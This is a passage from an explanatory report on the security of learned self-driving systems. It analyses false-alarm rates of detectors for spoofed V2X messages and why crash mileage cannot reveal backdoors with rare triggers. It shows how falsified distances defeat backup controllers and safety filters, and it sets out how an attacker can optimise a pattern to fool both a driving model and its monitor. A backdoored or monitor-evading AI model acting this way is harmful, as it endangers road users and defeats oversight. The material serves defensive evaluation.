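(0.915 × 0.0001) / (0.915 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.003

Only about one in 330 alarms is real. At ten exchanges a second, the car would get a false alarm about every three seconds.

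Detecting more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. That share is still 0.27% with a detection rate of 82%, which is close to the detailed results, and 0.33% with perfect detection. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.009%. The attack rate of one in 10,000 is also invented, and if attacks are rarer, the share of real alarms is even smaller.

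The calculation simplifies by treating the 3% as a rate per exchange. Zhang and colleagues counted false positives over whole lidar images and included alarms about ordinary perception errors. Many of the "false" alarms pointed to objects that the perception system had located inaccurately, which might be useful to flag anyway. More than 80% of the false alarms concerned spots over 60 metres from any honest car. If the car could ignore those spots without missing any attacks, the false positive rate would fall to about 0.6% and the share of alarms that are real would rise to 1.5%.

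False alarms are also a problem on the car's internal network, where traffic is heavier. If a CAN bus carries 2,000 messages a second, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 raises two false alarms every second.

### What to do with a doubtful alarm

A vehicle could reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If CAD's errors in successive frames were independent, it would raise three consecutive false alarms in 0.03³, or 0.0027%, of three-frame sequences without an attack, and it would detect 77% of attacks in all three frames. If one three-frame sequence in 10,000 were malicious, about 74% of the triple alarms would be real.

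But errors in successive frames aren't independent. If a hedge confuses the map in one frame, it will probably confuse it in the next. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of repeating. Three in a row then have a probability of

0.03 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 1.9%

and well under 1% of the triple alarms are real. Waiting also takes time, though at ten frames a second three frames cost only 0.2 seconds more than one.

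Receivers can also keep a trust score for each sender. If the score is simply the share of truthful exchanges, a car that tells the truth for 100 exchanges (ten seconds) and then lies in the next five still scores 100/105, or 95%. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested existing defences against attacks of five and seven frames. In the five-frame attacks, LUCIA and a trust-based method called MATE each caught roughly a quarter of the malicious cases and wrongly flagged about the same share of honest ones, so an alarm from either gave almost no evidence of an attack. ROBOSAC, which looks for a group of cars whose combined result agrees with the receiver's own perception, flagged about 1% of malicious cases and about 1% of honest ones. Privacy protection makes trust scores harder to maintain, because a sender that changes its pseudonym also loses its history, good or bad.

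A more promising reply is to match the response to the evidence. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, H is the harm that a response would prevent and C is what the response costs when the alarm is false, responding is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With p at 0.3%, H must be about 330 times as large as C. Emergency braking on a busy road doesn't meet this condition, because the car behind may not stop in time, but slowing down a little might. Assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the earlier formula gives a stopping distance of about 7.4 metres from 17 mph but only 3.5 metres from 10 mph. A car that receives a doubtful warning about a child behind an SUV could therefore slow to 10 mph until its own sensors can see past the SUV. This could prevent a collision if the child is there, and would delay the passengers by a few seconds if the warning is false.

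Slowing down after an alarm works only if alarms are fairly rare, since a car that slowed for every alarm in the example above would never return to normal speed. An attacker could also trigger alarms deliberately to hold up traffic. And slowing down helps only if the car detects a problem, which is difficult when an attacker quietly removes a real vehicle from its perception.

Medam warns that a car that discards suspicious messages might also discard a genuine emergency alert, and proposes four possible responses to a message: accept it, drop it, quarantine it, or pass it to a roadside computer that can compare reports from several vehicles. The car would have 10 milliseconds to choose, and the roadside computer would have up to 50. Medam hasn't tested this design, which needs a roadside computer within range.

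### How many cars are listening?

In 2026, the main direct risk from a false V2X message is probably a false warning on a dashboard. Volkswagen has built about 2.3 million cars in Europe that can exchange short warnings by radio and display them to the driver, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. The driver may brake, or look up and see an empty road. The article also mentions simulation studies in which cars partially brake in response to such warnings. If carmakers adopt that, a false message could slow a car without the driver doing anything.

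China has the most ambitious government programme, with full coverage in 20 cities and more than 11,000 roadside units. But TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) puts adoption in vehicles at only about 4% in 2025 and forecasts about 25% by 2030, if government mandates follow. The United States is further behind. Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to equip 20% of highways and 25% of major intersections by 2029, and the whole country by 2036. 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents a new deployment district in Atlanta as proof that large-scale V2X is practical, though 5GAA is the industry's own association.

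These figures describe equipment for short messages. Sharing lidar points or features requires sending much more data and having compatible perception software, and it still seems confined to research and road trials. Attacks on shared perception are therefore mostly a future risk, and designers have time to deal with them before customers depend on the technology.

Low adoption also weakens the defences that rely on witnesses. Suppose ten cars near the victim, not counting the attacker's, are in a position to see a false object, and 4% of all cars can share occupancy maps. The chance that at least one of the ten can contradict the attacker is

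1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

With 25% adoption, it rises to 94%. CAD would therefore work better as more cars joined, but only if carmakers agreed on a common format for the maps as well as the warnings.

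## What can road miles and simulation show about a learned driver?

A carmaker could answer many worries about false signs, poisoned clips and malicious messages by pointing to its cars' safety record, because a serious fault in a learned driver should eventually cause crashes that appear in the statistics. This argument is reasonable for faults that come up by chance, although it can take hundreds of millions of miles for them to show up.

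### How many miles without a death?

Suppose that a fleet causes a death with probability r in each mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If r is large, such a clean record is very unlikely. Statisticians usually reject any value of r that would give the record less than a 5% chance. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, n miles without a death show with 95% confidence that

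r < 3/n

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning in 2016 for the American research organisation RAND. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing a lower rate takes

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the same method would require about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Injuries need far less driving because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

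*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND, the carmaker Volvo and the driving-technology supplier Mobileye for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't seem to affect these figures much, because the 275 million miles come from the exact formula and 96 deaths are enough for the bell curve to work well.

### The record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, just short of the 275 million that RAND's test requires even when there are no deaths. At the 2013 rate, US traffic would kill about three people over the same distance. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result.

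Waymo does compare its less severe crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties on similar roads, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
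| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Among injury crashes, the improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of an expected 169. Other drivers probably caused many of these. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, most of them Waymo's. The driverless car hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another car hit it from behind.

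*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares about 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024, with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Streetsblog (2026) suspects that inconsistent police reporting may have affected the figure. In Austin, Waymo had 4% more crashes per mile than human drivers, but it drove relatively few miles there.

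These comparisons are open to good objections, but none seems large enough to overturn the result. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims for newer human-driven cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

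Empty taxis are harder to account for, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes hurt somebody. However, Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

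The record also covers limited conditions. Analysts object that the taxis drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow. The result doesn't apply to other companies either. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless miles.

### A clean record and a hidden backdoor

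The mileage argument assumes that dangers arise by chance and at a steady rate, but an attacker can keep a danger from appearing on the road until the day of the attack.

Suppose that somebody has planted a backdoor in a driving model, and that ordinary traffic happens to produce its trigger with probability q per mile. In n miles, the fleet should encounter the trigger about qn times, and its chance of never encountering it is e^(−qn). Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, this gives:

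| How often ordinary traffic produces the trigger | Expected encounters | Chance of no encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 27,130 | Practically zero |
| Once in 100 million miles | 2.7 | 6.6% |
| Once in 10 billion miles | 0.03 | 97.3% |

A good record is therefore strong evidence against a backdoor with a common trigger, such as a delivery rider in yellow, if the backdoor reliably causes crashes. But an attacker can make a rare trigger by combining two ordinary things. If each appears in one of every 100,000 miles a fleet drives, and they are unrelated, both will appear in the same mile only once in 10 billion miles.

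If the car crashes with probability c when it encounters the trigger, the backdoor adds

q × c

to the crash rate. Road miles can show that this product is small. They can't show that c is small, because a car that crashes at every trigger still has a good record if q is almost zero. When the attacker places the trigger beside a busy road, q rises and the old record no longer describes the risk. Every car with the same model also becomes vulnerable at once, whereas the formula treats each mile as independent. A good safety record and an unknown backdoor are perfectly compatible.

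The same reasoning applies to an optimised sticker or a false V2X message, since a fleet may drive for years before anyone tries either. An attack could also already be in the crash files, unrecognised. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and Jang used a language model to sort them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model identified this from the description in only seven. Descriptions that leave such a basic fact unclear may not reveal that something fooled the car.

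### Choosing situations to test

With scenario testing, testers can study a rare situation without waiting for it to occur. They describe the situation, set its details and run the driving software through it, often in a simulator. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) recommended simulated tests of the whole system after finding that the usual checks, such as reviewing source code, don't work on neural networks.

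The crash in Santa Monica, for example, could become a scenario with a double-parked SUV and a child who runs into the street. Its details would include the speeds of the car and the child, the distance between them when she appears, the light and the state of the road. Six such details with ten possible values each give a million versions, so somebody has to choose which to run.

For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden about how they choose critical scenarios. They still did this mostly by hand. Experts listed hazards, or worked out the limits of a system's operational design domain and created scenarios at those limits. This is a good start, but one interviewee said it "soon hits the ceiling on the coverage".

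Recorded driving can reveal situations that the experts missed. Engineers at one carmaker searched hundreds of thousands of kilometres of recorded driving for anything that made an automatic braking system brake hard for no reason, and turned what they found into tests. But accident records come from human drivers, so they include many crashes caused by alcohol or speeding, which matter less for a driverless car, and leave out hazards that people routinely avoid. A company that changes its sensors may also have to collect its recordings again.

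Attacks hardly came up in the interviews. One interviewee noted that SOTIF, the safety standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, did not yet include scenarios in which someone hijacks the vehicle, and wanted tests to include malicious behaviour by other road users. Two others rotated images or partly covered objects in them to find weaknesses in perception. This comes closer to testing an attack, although a partly covered sign is much easier to think of than an optimised pattern. The interviews took place in one country in 2022, so they may not represent current practice.

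### Letting software look for failures

Failure search automates part of the choice. A program runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to crashing, changes the details slightly and tries again. A common measure is

time to collision = distance / closing speed

A car 20 metres from a cyclist and closing at 10 m/s has two seconds before it hits them. If a search program moves the cyclist's starting point in the simulation and this time drops to 1.5 seconds, the program moves the point further in the same direction. The tester doesn't have to imagine the scenario that ends in a crash, but does have to choose which details can vary and how to measure danger. Few of the people Song and colleagues interviewed used such searches, though all were interested. Some worried that a search would find situations too unlikely to matter.

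A backdoor might escape the search even if the details include its trigger, because the search relies on near misses. In the passing-cars experiment, the researchers used decoys to train the victim to drive normally when traffic almost matched the trigger. A search would then find few near misses to guide it to the right combination, and might never reach it.

Importance sampling estimates how often failures would happen in ordinary traffic. The tester makes dangerous events much more common in the simulator, then gives each resulting crash less weight:

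estimated crash rate = (sum of the weights of all crashes) / (number of simulated drives)

weight = (natural probability of the drive) / (its probability in the test)

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen on every second drive. Each crash after such a cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 1,000 simulated drives produce ten of these crashes, the estimate is

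10 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000002

or one crash in 500,000 drives. Simulating ordinary traffic would take about 500,000 drives to produce even one such crash.

In 2023, researchers used this approach with a method called dense deep reinforcement learning. They trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to choose when to make a dangerous move, and which one. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and add little to the training, so the researchers removed them. In one comparison, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 short drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. The researchers then drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

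These reductions are huge, but the tester still needs a realistic model of normal traffic, because the weights depend on it. The study mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, rather than conditions such as the weather. On the tracks, the other cars existed only in software, so the Lincoln's cameras and lidar could not detect them. The tests therefore covered driving decisions better than perception.

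The weights also cause a problem for security. Suppose the tester includes a trigger in one drive out of ten, and the car crashes every time the trigger appears. If the trigger's natural probability is one in 10 billion drives, each crash gets a weight of one in a billion and adds almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate would be correct for ordinary traffic but useless for predicting an attack, because nobody knows the probability that an attacker will choose a particular trigger. A tester who finds such a crash should report it separately, whatever its weight.

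Simulator error limits all of these methods. If the simulated tyres grip too well and the crash rate comes out 30% too low, a million more runs will make the estimate more precise but leave it 30% too low. Every interviewee mentioned using simulation, but one said there was no good framework for assessing its accuracy. Attacks add to the difficulty because a pattern that fools a model through a real camera may not fool it in a computer-generated image, and vice versa.

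A simulator that learns from fleet data could hide the attack. BadDreamer's poisoned world model predicted that delivery riders in yellow would vanish. If a carmaker trained its simulator on the same poisoned clips, riders might vanish in simulation too, and the driving model would pass the test because it had no riders to avoid. Nobody seems to have tested this, but training the simulator on separate data would reduce the risk.

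### After each retraining

A crash record applies to the models that produced it, and those models keep changing. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine all its driverless software releases. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up a larger share because its fleet has grown.

Suppose 20 versions had each driven about 13.6 million miles. If one version's miles included no deaths, the 3/n formula would put its death rate below 22 per 100 million miles, 20 times the human rate in RAND's calculation. Injuries would be more informative. At the average rates, each version would have about nine injury crashes, compared with 51 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo would probably notice if a new version became much worse at everyday driving, but a rise in deaths could go undetected. Even at 5 million miles a week, a version would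 have to stay unchanged for 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles.

Waymo releases new software without waiting for those miles. It tests each candidate against set criteria, then uses the road record to check whether this process works. A long record across many versions is good evidence that the process catches ordinary faults. It is much weaker evidence that the process would catch a backdoor, because there may never have been one to catch.

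It would also be wasteful to ignore the old miles completely, since a new version usually has much in common with the last. One could count them at a discount:

effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

Here w is between 0 (the old miles are worthless) and 1 (the change makes no difference). Nobody knows w, and it can differ between dangers. An update that only improves motorway merging may leave w close to 1 for the risk of hitting pedestrians in cities. But if the update's training data include poisoned clips, w is 0 for the new trigger, however many times the old model drove past that trigger safely.

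Regression tests, which repeat the same tests on every release, restore part of the lost evidence. Two of the interviewees said that developers need a growing catalogue of scenarios for these tests. If a new version passes 10,000 scenarios sampled at random from situations on the road, the 3/n formula gives a failure rate below 0.03%. In practice, a catalogue contains situations that experts thought of or that caused trouble before, so this bound doesn't apply to driving on the road. If developers also train the model on scenarios it has failed, a pass may show only that it has memorised the catalogue.

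Testers can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every case in which they disagree. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, because the recordings supply the situations. But it won't reveal a backdoor that both versions share, or a new one whose trigger appears in none of the recordings. One interviewee suggested a similar comparison between the system in control of a car and another running in shadow mode.

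## Can proofs or a backup controller limit what a learned controller does?

Crash records and scenario tests cover only situations that a car has met or that somebody thought to try. Formal verification covers a whole set of situations at once. It is a mathematical proof that, for every input x in a stated set X, the output of a network f stays in a stated set Y:

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

If a backdoor pushes the output out of Y for even one input in X, no valid proof exists, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a rare trigger inside X. It is hard to choose an X that includes what an attacker might do, and then to complete the proof.

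### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is h₁ − h₂. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. It puts h₁ between 1.7 and 2.3, and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest output is then the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, and the highest output is the reverse:

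[1.7 − 1.2, 2.3 − 0.8] = [0.5, 1.5]

The true range is narrower. Both units always receive positive numbers here, so ReLU changes nothing and the output is

(2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 2x₂

which lies in [0.7, 1.3]. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it combines values that can't occur together. For h₁ to be 1.7, x₁ must be 0.9, but for h₂ to be 1.2, x₁ must be 1.1.

The wider range is still valid because it contains every possible output, and it is enough to prove that the output never falls below 0.4. But if the output must never fall below 0.6, interval arithmetic can't prove that the network meets this requirement, even though it does.

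More layers make the problem worse. Suppose a second layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁ − h₂), and the output is now the first minus the second. The true output is 2h₂, which lies in [1.6, 2.4]. Interval arithmetic gives [2.5, 3.5] for the first unit and [0.5, 1.5] for the second, so it gives [1.0, 3.0] for the output. The estimated range was about 1.7 times as wide as the true range after one layer, and is 2.5 times as wide after two. If each further layer also multiplied this ratio by 1.5, ten more layers would make the estimated range about 144 times as wide as the true one.

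Better tools carry formulas forward instead of plain numbers, a method called linear bound propagation. In the first example, a tool would keep the formulas h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ and find the exact range. When a unit's input can be either positive or negative, no single straight line describes the ReLU, so the tool uses one line above it and one below, which brings back some of the error. If the result is too loose, the tool can split the problem into two cases, one for each sign of the input, and bound each separately. Splitting on thirty such units could produce more than a billion cases, so a good tool has to choose its splits well and discard most cases early.

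### How large a network can the tools handle?

The best recent evidence comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, who compared 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with case splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by a proof or by finding a counterexample. These are some of its results:

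| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

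The image classifier was the largest network in the competition. The first release of NVIDIA's Alpamayo has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many, though NVIDIA also intends it for training smaller models that would run in cars.

Size is only part of the problem, because each of the 18 proofs for the image classifier covers a single photograph. It shows that changing between one and all 150,528 of the input values, within a stated limit, will not alter the classification. Each new photograph needs its own proof, but a car's camera takes many pictures a second and the tools had an average of 20 minutes per question.

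The traffic-sign results are more discouraging. The most accurate of the three networks classified 96% of German test signs correctly. The tools had to prove that a sign's classification would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. No tool managed this in any of the 45 cases. These networks may be unusually fragile because they store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save computing power. As with the other faint changes to whole images, a sticker can't produce these brightness changes. A carmaker could define X as every image in which a small patch takes any colours, but it would need a separate proof for each position of the patch, and none of those proofs would cover a delivery rider in yellow.

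The transformer benchmark uses deliberately small, shallow networks because transformers, which are common in driving models, are hard to verify. The winner produced proofs for 123 of the 200 questions, but another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200.

The image generator is closest to a driving problem. It produces a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tools checked whether the estimate stayed close to the chosen distance when that distance and four other numbers controlling the rest of the scene varied slightly. This includes the camera image in the proof, but X then contains only images the generator can produce. These images are at most 64 pixels wide, and few are likely to contain an attacker's pattern.

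Even a completed proof can be wrong if the tool that produced it is faulty. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second and was written mostly by an AI coding program in two months, gave none.

Rounding can also lead tools to contradictory results. On 50 questions about a cruise controller, the winner gave 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one question received both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this when the violation is smaller than 0.0001, because computers round their results and the proofs assume exact arithmetic. A carmaker could avoid the problem by requiring a margin larger than any rounding error.

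### From one decision to five seconds of driving

Each command from a controller changes what it receives next, so a proof about one output doesn't show that the car stays safe. Closed-loop verification therefore combines the neural network with equations for the vehicle's motion. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tried four tools on 12 such problems, including adaptive cruise control.

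In the cruise control problem, the network has five layers of 20 neurons. It receives five numbers, among them the car's own speed and the distance to the car in front, and issues an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. Both cars follow the same equations:

rate of change of position = v

rate of change of v = a

rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

Here v is speed, a is acceleration and c is the commanded acceleration. The last term stands for air drag. The car in front suddenly brakes with c = −2, and the distance D between the cars must satisfy

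D ≥ 10 + 1.4v

for the next five seconds, where v is the speed of the car behind.

A tool starts with every permitted combination of positions and speeds. The rear car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s, the front car at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The tool bounds the network's command over this set, then uses the equations to bound where both cars could be 0.1 seconds later. It repeats the process from each new set, covering five seconds in 50 steps. Any overestimate carries over into the next step. If each step made the set 1% too wide, it would be 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and about 145 times too wide after 500.

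All four tools verified the cruise controller, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. (The fastest assumed that the network adjusts its command continuously, which makes the problem slightly different.)

However, the requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rear car simply holds its speed. Leaving out drag and the delay before the front car's brakes take full effect, the smallest gap after five seconds is about

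79 + (32 × 5 − ½ × 2 × 5²) − 30.2 × 5 = 63 m

The required distance is only 52.3 metres, so a car that never braked would pass, even though it would violate the requirement within seven seconds and hit the car in front after about ten. The proof rules out some dangerous behaviour, such as strong acceleration towards the braking car, but it doesn't show that the controller would brake in time.

Controllers are harder to verify over longer periods. The longest period that any tool verified in full was 20 seconds, for a cart steadied by a rotating weight, and that controller makes only one decision per second. One tool covered 40 seconds of a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, but only after Sasaki and colleagues' participants halved the range of starting speeds. Another covered 500 decisions by a controller balancing a pole on a cart, but from a set of starting states only 40% as wide as the original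 in each dimension.

Every controller in the competition had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, whereas an end-to-end driving model takes whole camera images as input. Entrants solved essentially the same set of problems as in 2025.

Training a controller with verification in mind can make the proof much faster. In one problem, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. This could help with a small controller inside a car, even if the main driving model remains far too large to verify.

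### Proofs for the code around the model

Verification has advanced much faster for conventional software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor.

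Similar proofs could protect a car from a malformed radio message or image file that would otherwise crash the program reading it. They cover the code around a learned model but not the model's outputs, so a program with no memory errors can still run a network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

But if engineers can verify ordinary code, they can put a small amount of it between the learned model and the brakes. Borg and colleagues recommended this approach in 2018, calling it a "safety cage". The three designs below are versions of it, and all depend on measurements that an attacker may be able to falsify.

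### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller, here the learned model, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The learned model drives most of the time, but a switch transfers control to the simple controller before the car reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned model because the switch can override any of its commands.

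Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can brake at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second, so by the stopping-distance formula it needs

20² / (2 × 8) + 20 × 0.5 = 35 m

The switch must therefore act when the obstacle is at least 35 metres away. If an attacker makes every distance appear 10 metres longer, the switch acts at a true distance of 25 metres. The car uses up 10 of those during the delay, brakes over the remaining 15, and hits the obstacle at

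√(20² − 2 × 8 × 15) ≈ 12.6 m/s

or about 45 km/h. The proof about the backup controller is still correct, but it assumed a true distance. If the attacker makes distances appear shorter instead, the backup brakes too early, or for an obstacle that is no danger at all.

### A limit on each command

A control barrier function intervenes more gently, by adjusting the learned controller's commands instead of replacing it. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. They then allow only commands that satisfy

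dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. If the learned controller proposes a command that breaks the inequality, a filter picks the nearest command that satisfies it.

For the cruise control problem, one could try h = D − 10 − 1.4v. The inequality then limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ (v_front − v + αh) / 1.4

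Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s, 62 metres behind a car doing 25 m/s, and α is 0.5. Then h is 10 and the acceleration limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If an attacker adds 10 metres to the measured distance, the filter computes h as 20 and the limit rises to about 3.6 m/s², which would let the learned controller accelerate hard towards the slower car.

A constant error does limited damage in the long run. The filter keeps the measured gap above 10 + 1.4v, so with a 10-metre error the true gap stays above 1.4v. Losing those 10 metres is survivable at motorway speed but leaves no margin when the cars come to a standstill. The damage has no such limit if the error keeps growing or if the attacker hides the other car completely.

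The inequality is also useless if the car can't obey it. If the front car is doing only 10 m/s and the gap is 52 metres, the formula requires braking at 14.3 m/s², well beyond the 8 m/s² assumed above, so this h is not a true barrier function for all traffic. The hard part of the method is finding a function that always leaves a command the car can carry out, and some researchers train a neural network to do it. The "safety certificates" in the competition table are such networks. The tools checked the 12 certificates over the whole permitted range of states, and half were wrong somewhere. Such a check would also expose a rare trigger within that range, but these systems had only two to six state variables.

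### A rule for the distance to the car in front

Rule-based safe distances start from the worst case that the designers are willing to consider. Mobileye published the best-known set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in 2017. Its minimum distance behind another car is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v_front² / 2B

The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 6 and B is 8 m/s², the rule gives

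10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m

Anyone can check this arithmetic, which is a big advantage over a learned model. But if an attacker adds 10 metres to the measured distance, the car may follow at a true distance of 12 metres. If the worst case then occurs, it would hit the front car while travelling about 8 m/s faster than it. A false speed can be even more effective. If the front car appears to travel at 25 m/s instead of 20, the required distance drops from 22 metres to about 8.

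All three guards can allow for a limited error by subtracting it from every measured distance. Against the half-metre shifts used in the attack on shared perception, the vehicle would give up only half a metre of road. This can't help against an attack that makes a vehicle vanish, because no reasonable allowance is large enough to make up for a missing vehicle.

The better protection is a second measurement that the attacker would have to falsify separately. A guard could, for example, use whichever distance is shorter, the camera's or the radar's. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor with a probability of 10%, and the two are independent. To hide a real obstacle, the attacker must fool both, which succeeds 1% of the time. To create a false one, either sensor will do, so the chance is

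1 − 0.9² = 19%

The guard becomes much harder to trick into a collision but easier to trick into braking. Adding radar helps only if the guard receives the radar data directly. If a learned model combines the data from both sensors before the guard gets a distance, one successful attack on that model defeats both sensors.

### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

The guards above check distances and speeds. Another kind of runtime monitor checks the learned model itself and raises an alarm when the model's input looks unlike the training data or its output looks unreliable. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) reviewed several such monitors in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*.

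A model's own confidence is an unreliable warning signal, because networks tend to be overconfident and can assign high confidence to wrong answers on manipulated or unfamiliar images. A more careful method runs the network many times with different parts randomly switched off and treats widely varying answers as a sign of uncertainty. One such monitor for an end-to-end steering model needed 128 runs per decision. If each run took 5 milliseconds and the computer did them one after another, the check would take 0.64 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s covers about 19 metres. Mohseni and colleagues preferred to train a second network to predict the first one's errors, which takes less computation but adds another learned model that somebody has to trust.

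Error rates depend heavily on the test. In a 2018 experiment, Liang, Li and Srikant set their detectors to accept 95% of familiar photographs. A detector that checked the network's confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while their improved method missed 4.3%. Both still rejected one familiar photograph in 20, which in a car processing ten images a second would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. The test also used small photographs from different collections, which are probably easier to tell apart than a normal street and a street with one manipulated sign.

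None of those photographs was designed to deceive the detector. An attacker who knows the monitor can include it in the search for a pattern:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y*) + λ s(x + δ)

The first term is small when the model gives the attacker's answer y*, and the second is small when the monitor's alarm score s is low. The monitor still helps by restricting the attacker's choice of patterns, but its error rate on ordinary unfamiliar images no longer predicts how often it will catch an attack. Mohseni and colleagues classed deliberate manipulation as a security problem, separate from the safety failures that their monitors addressed.

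### Stopping can be what the attacker wants

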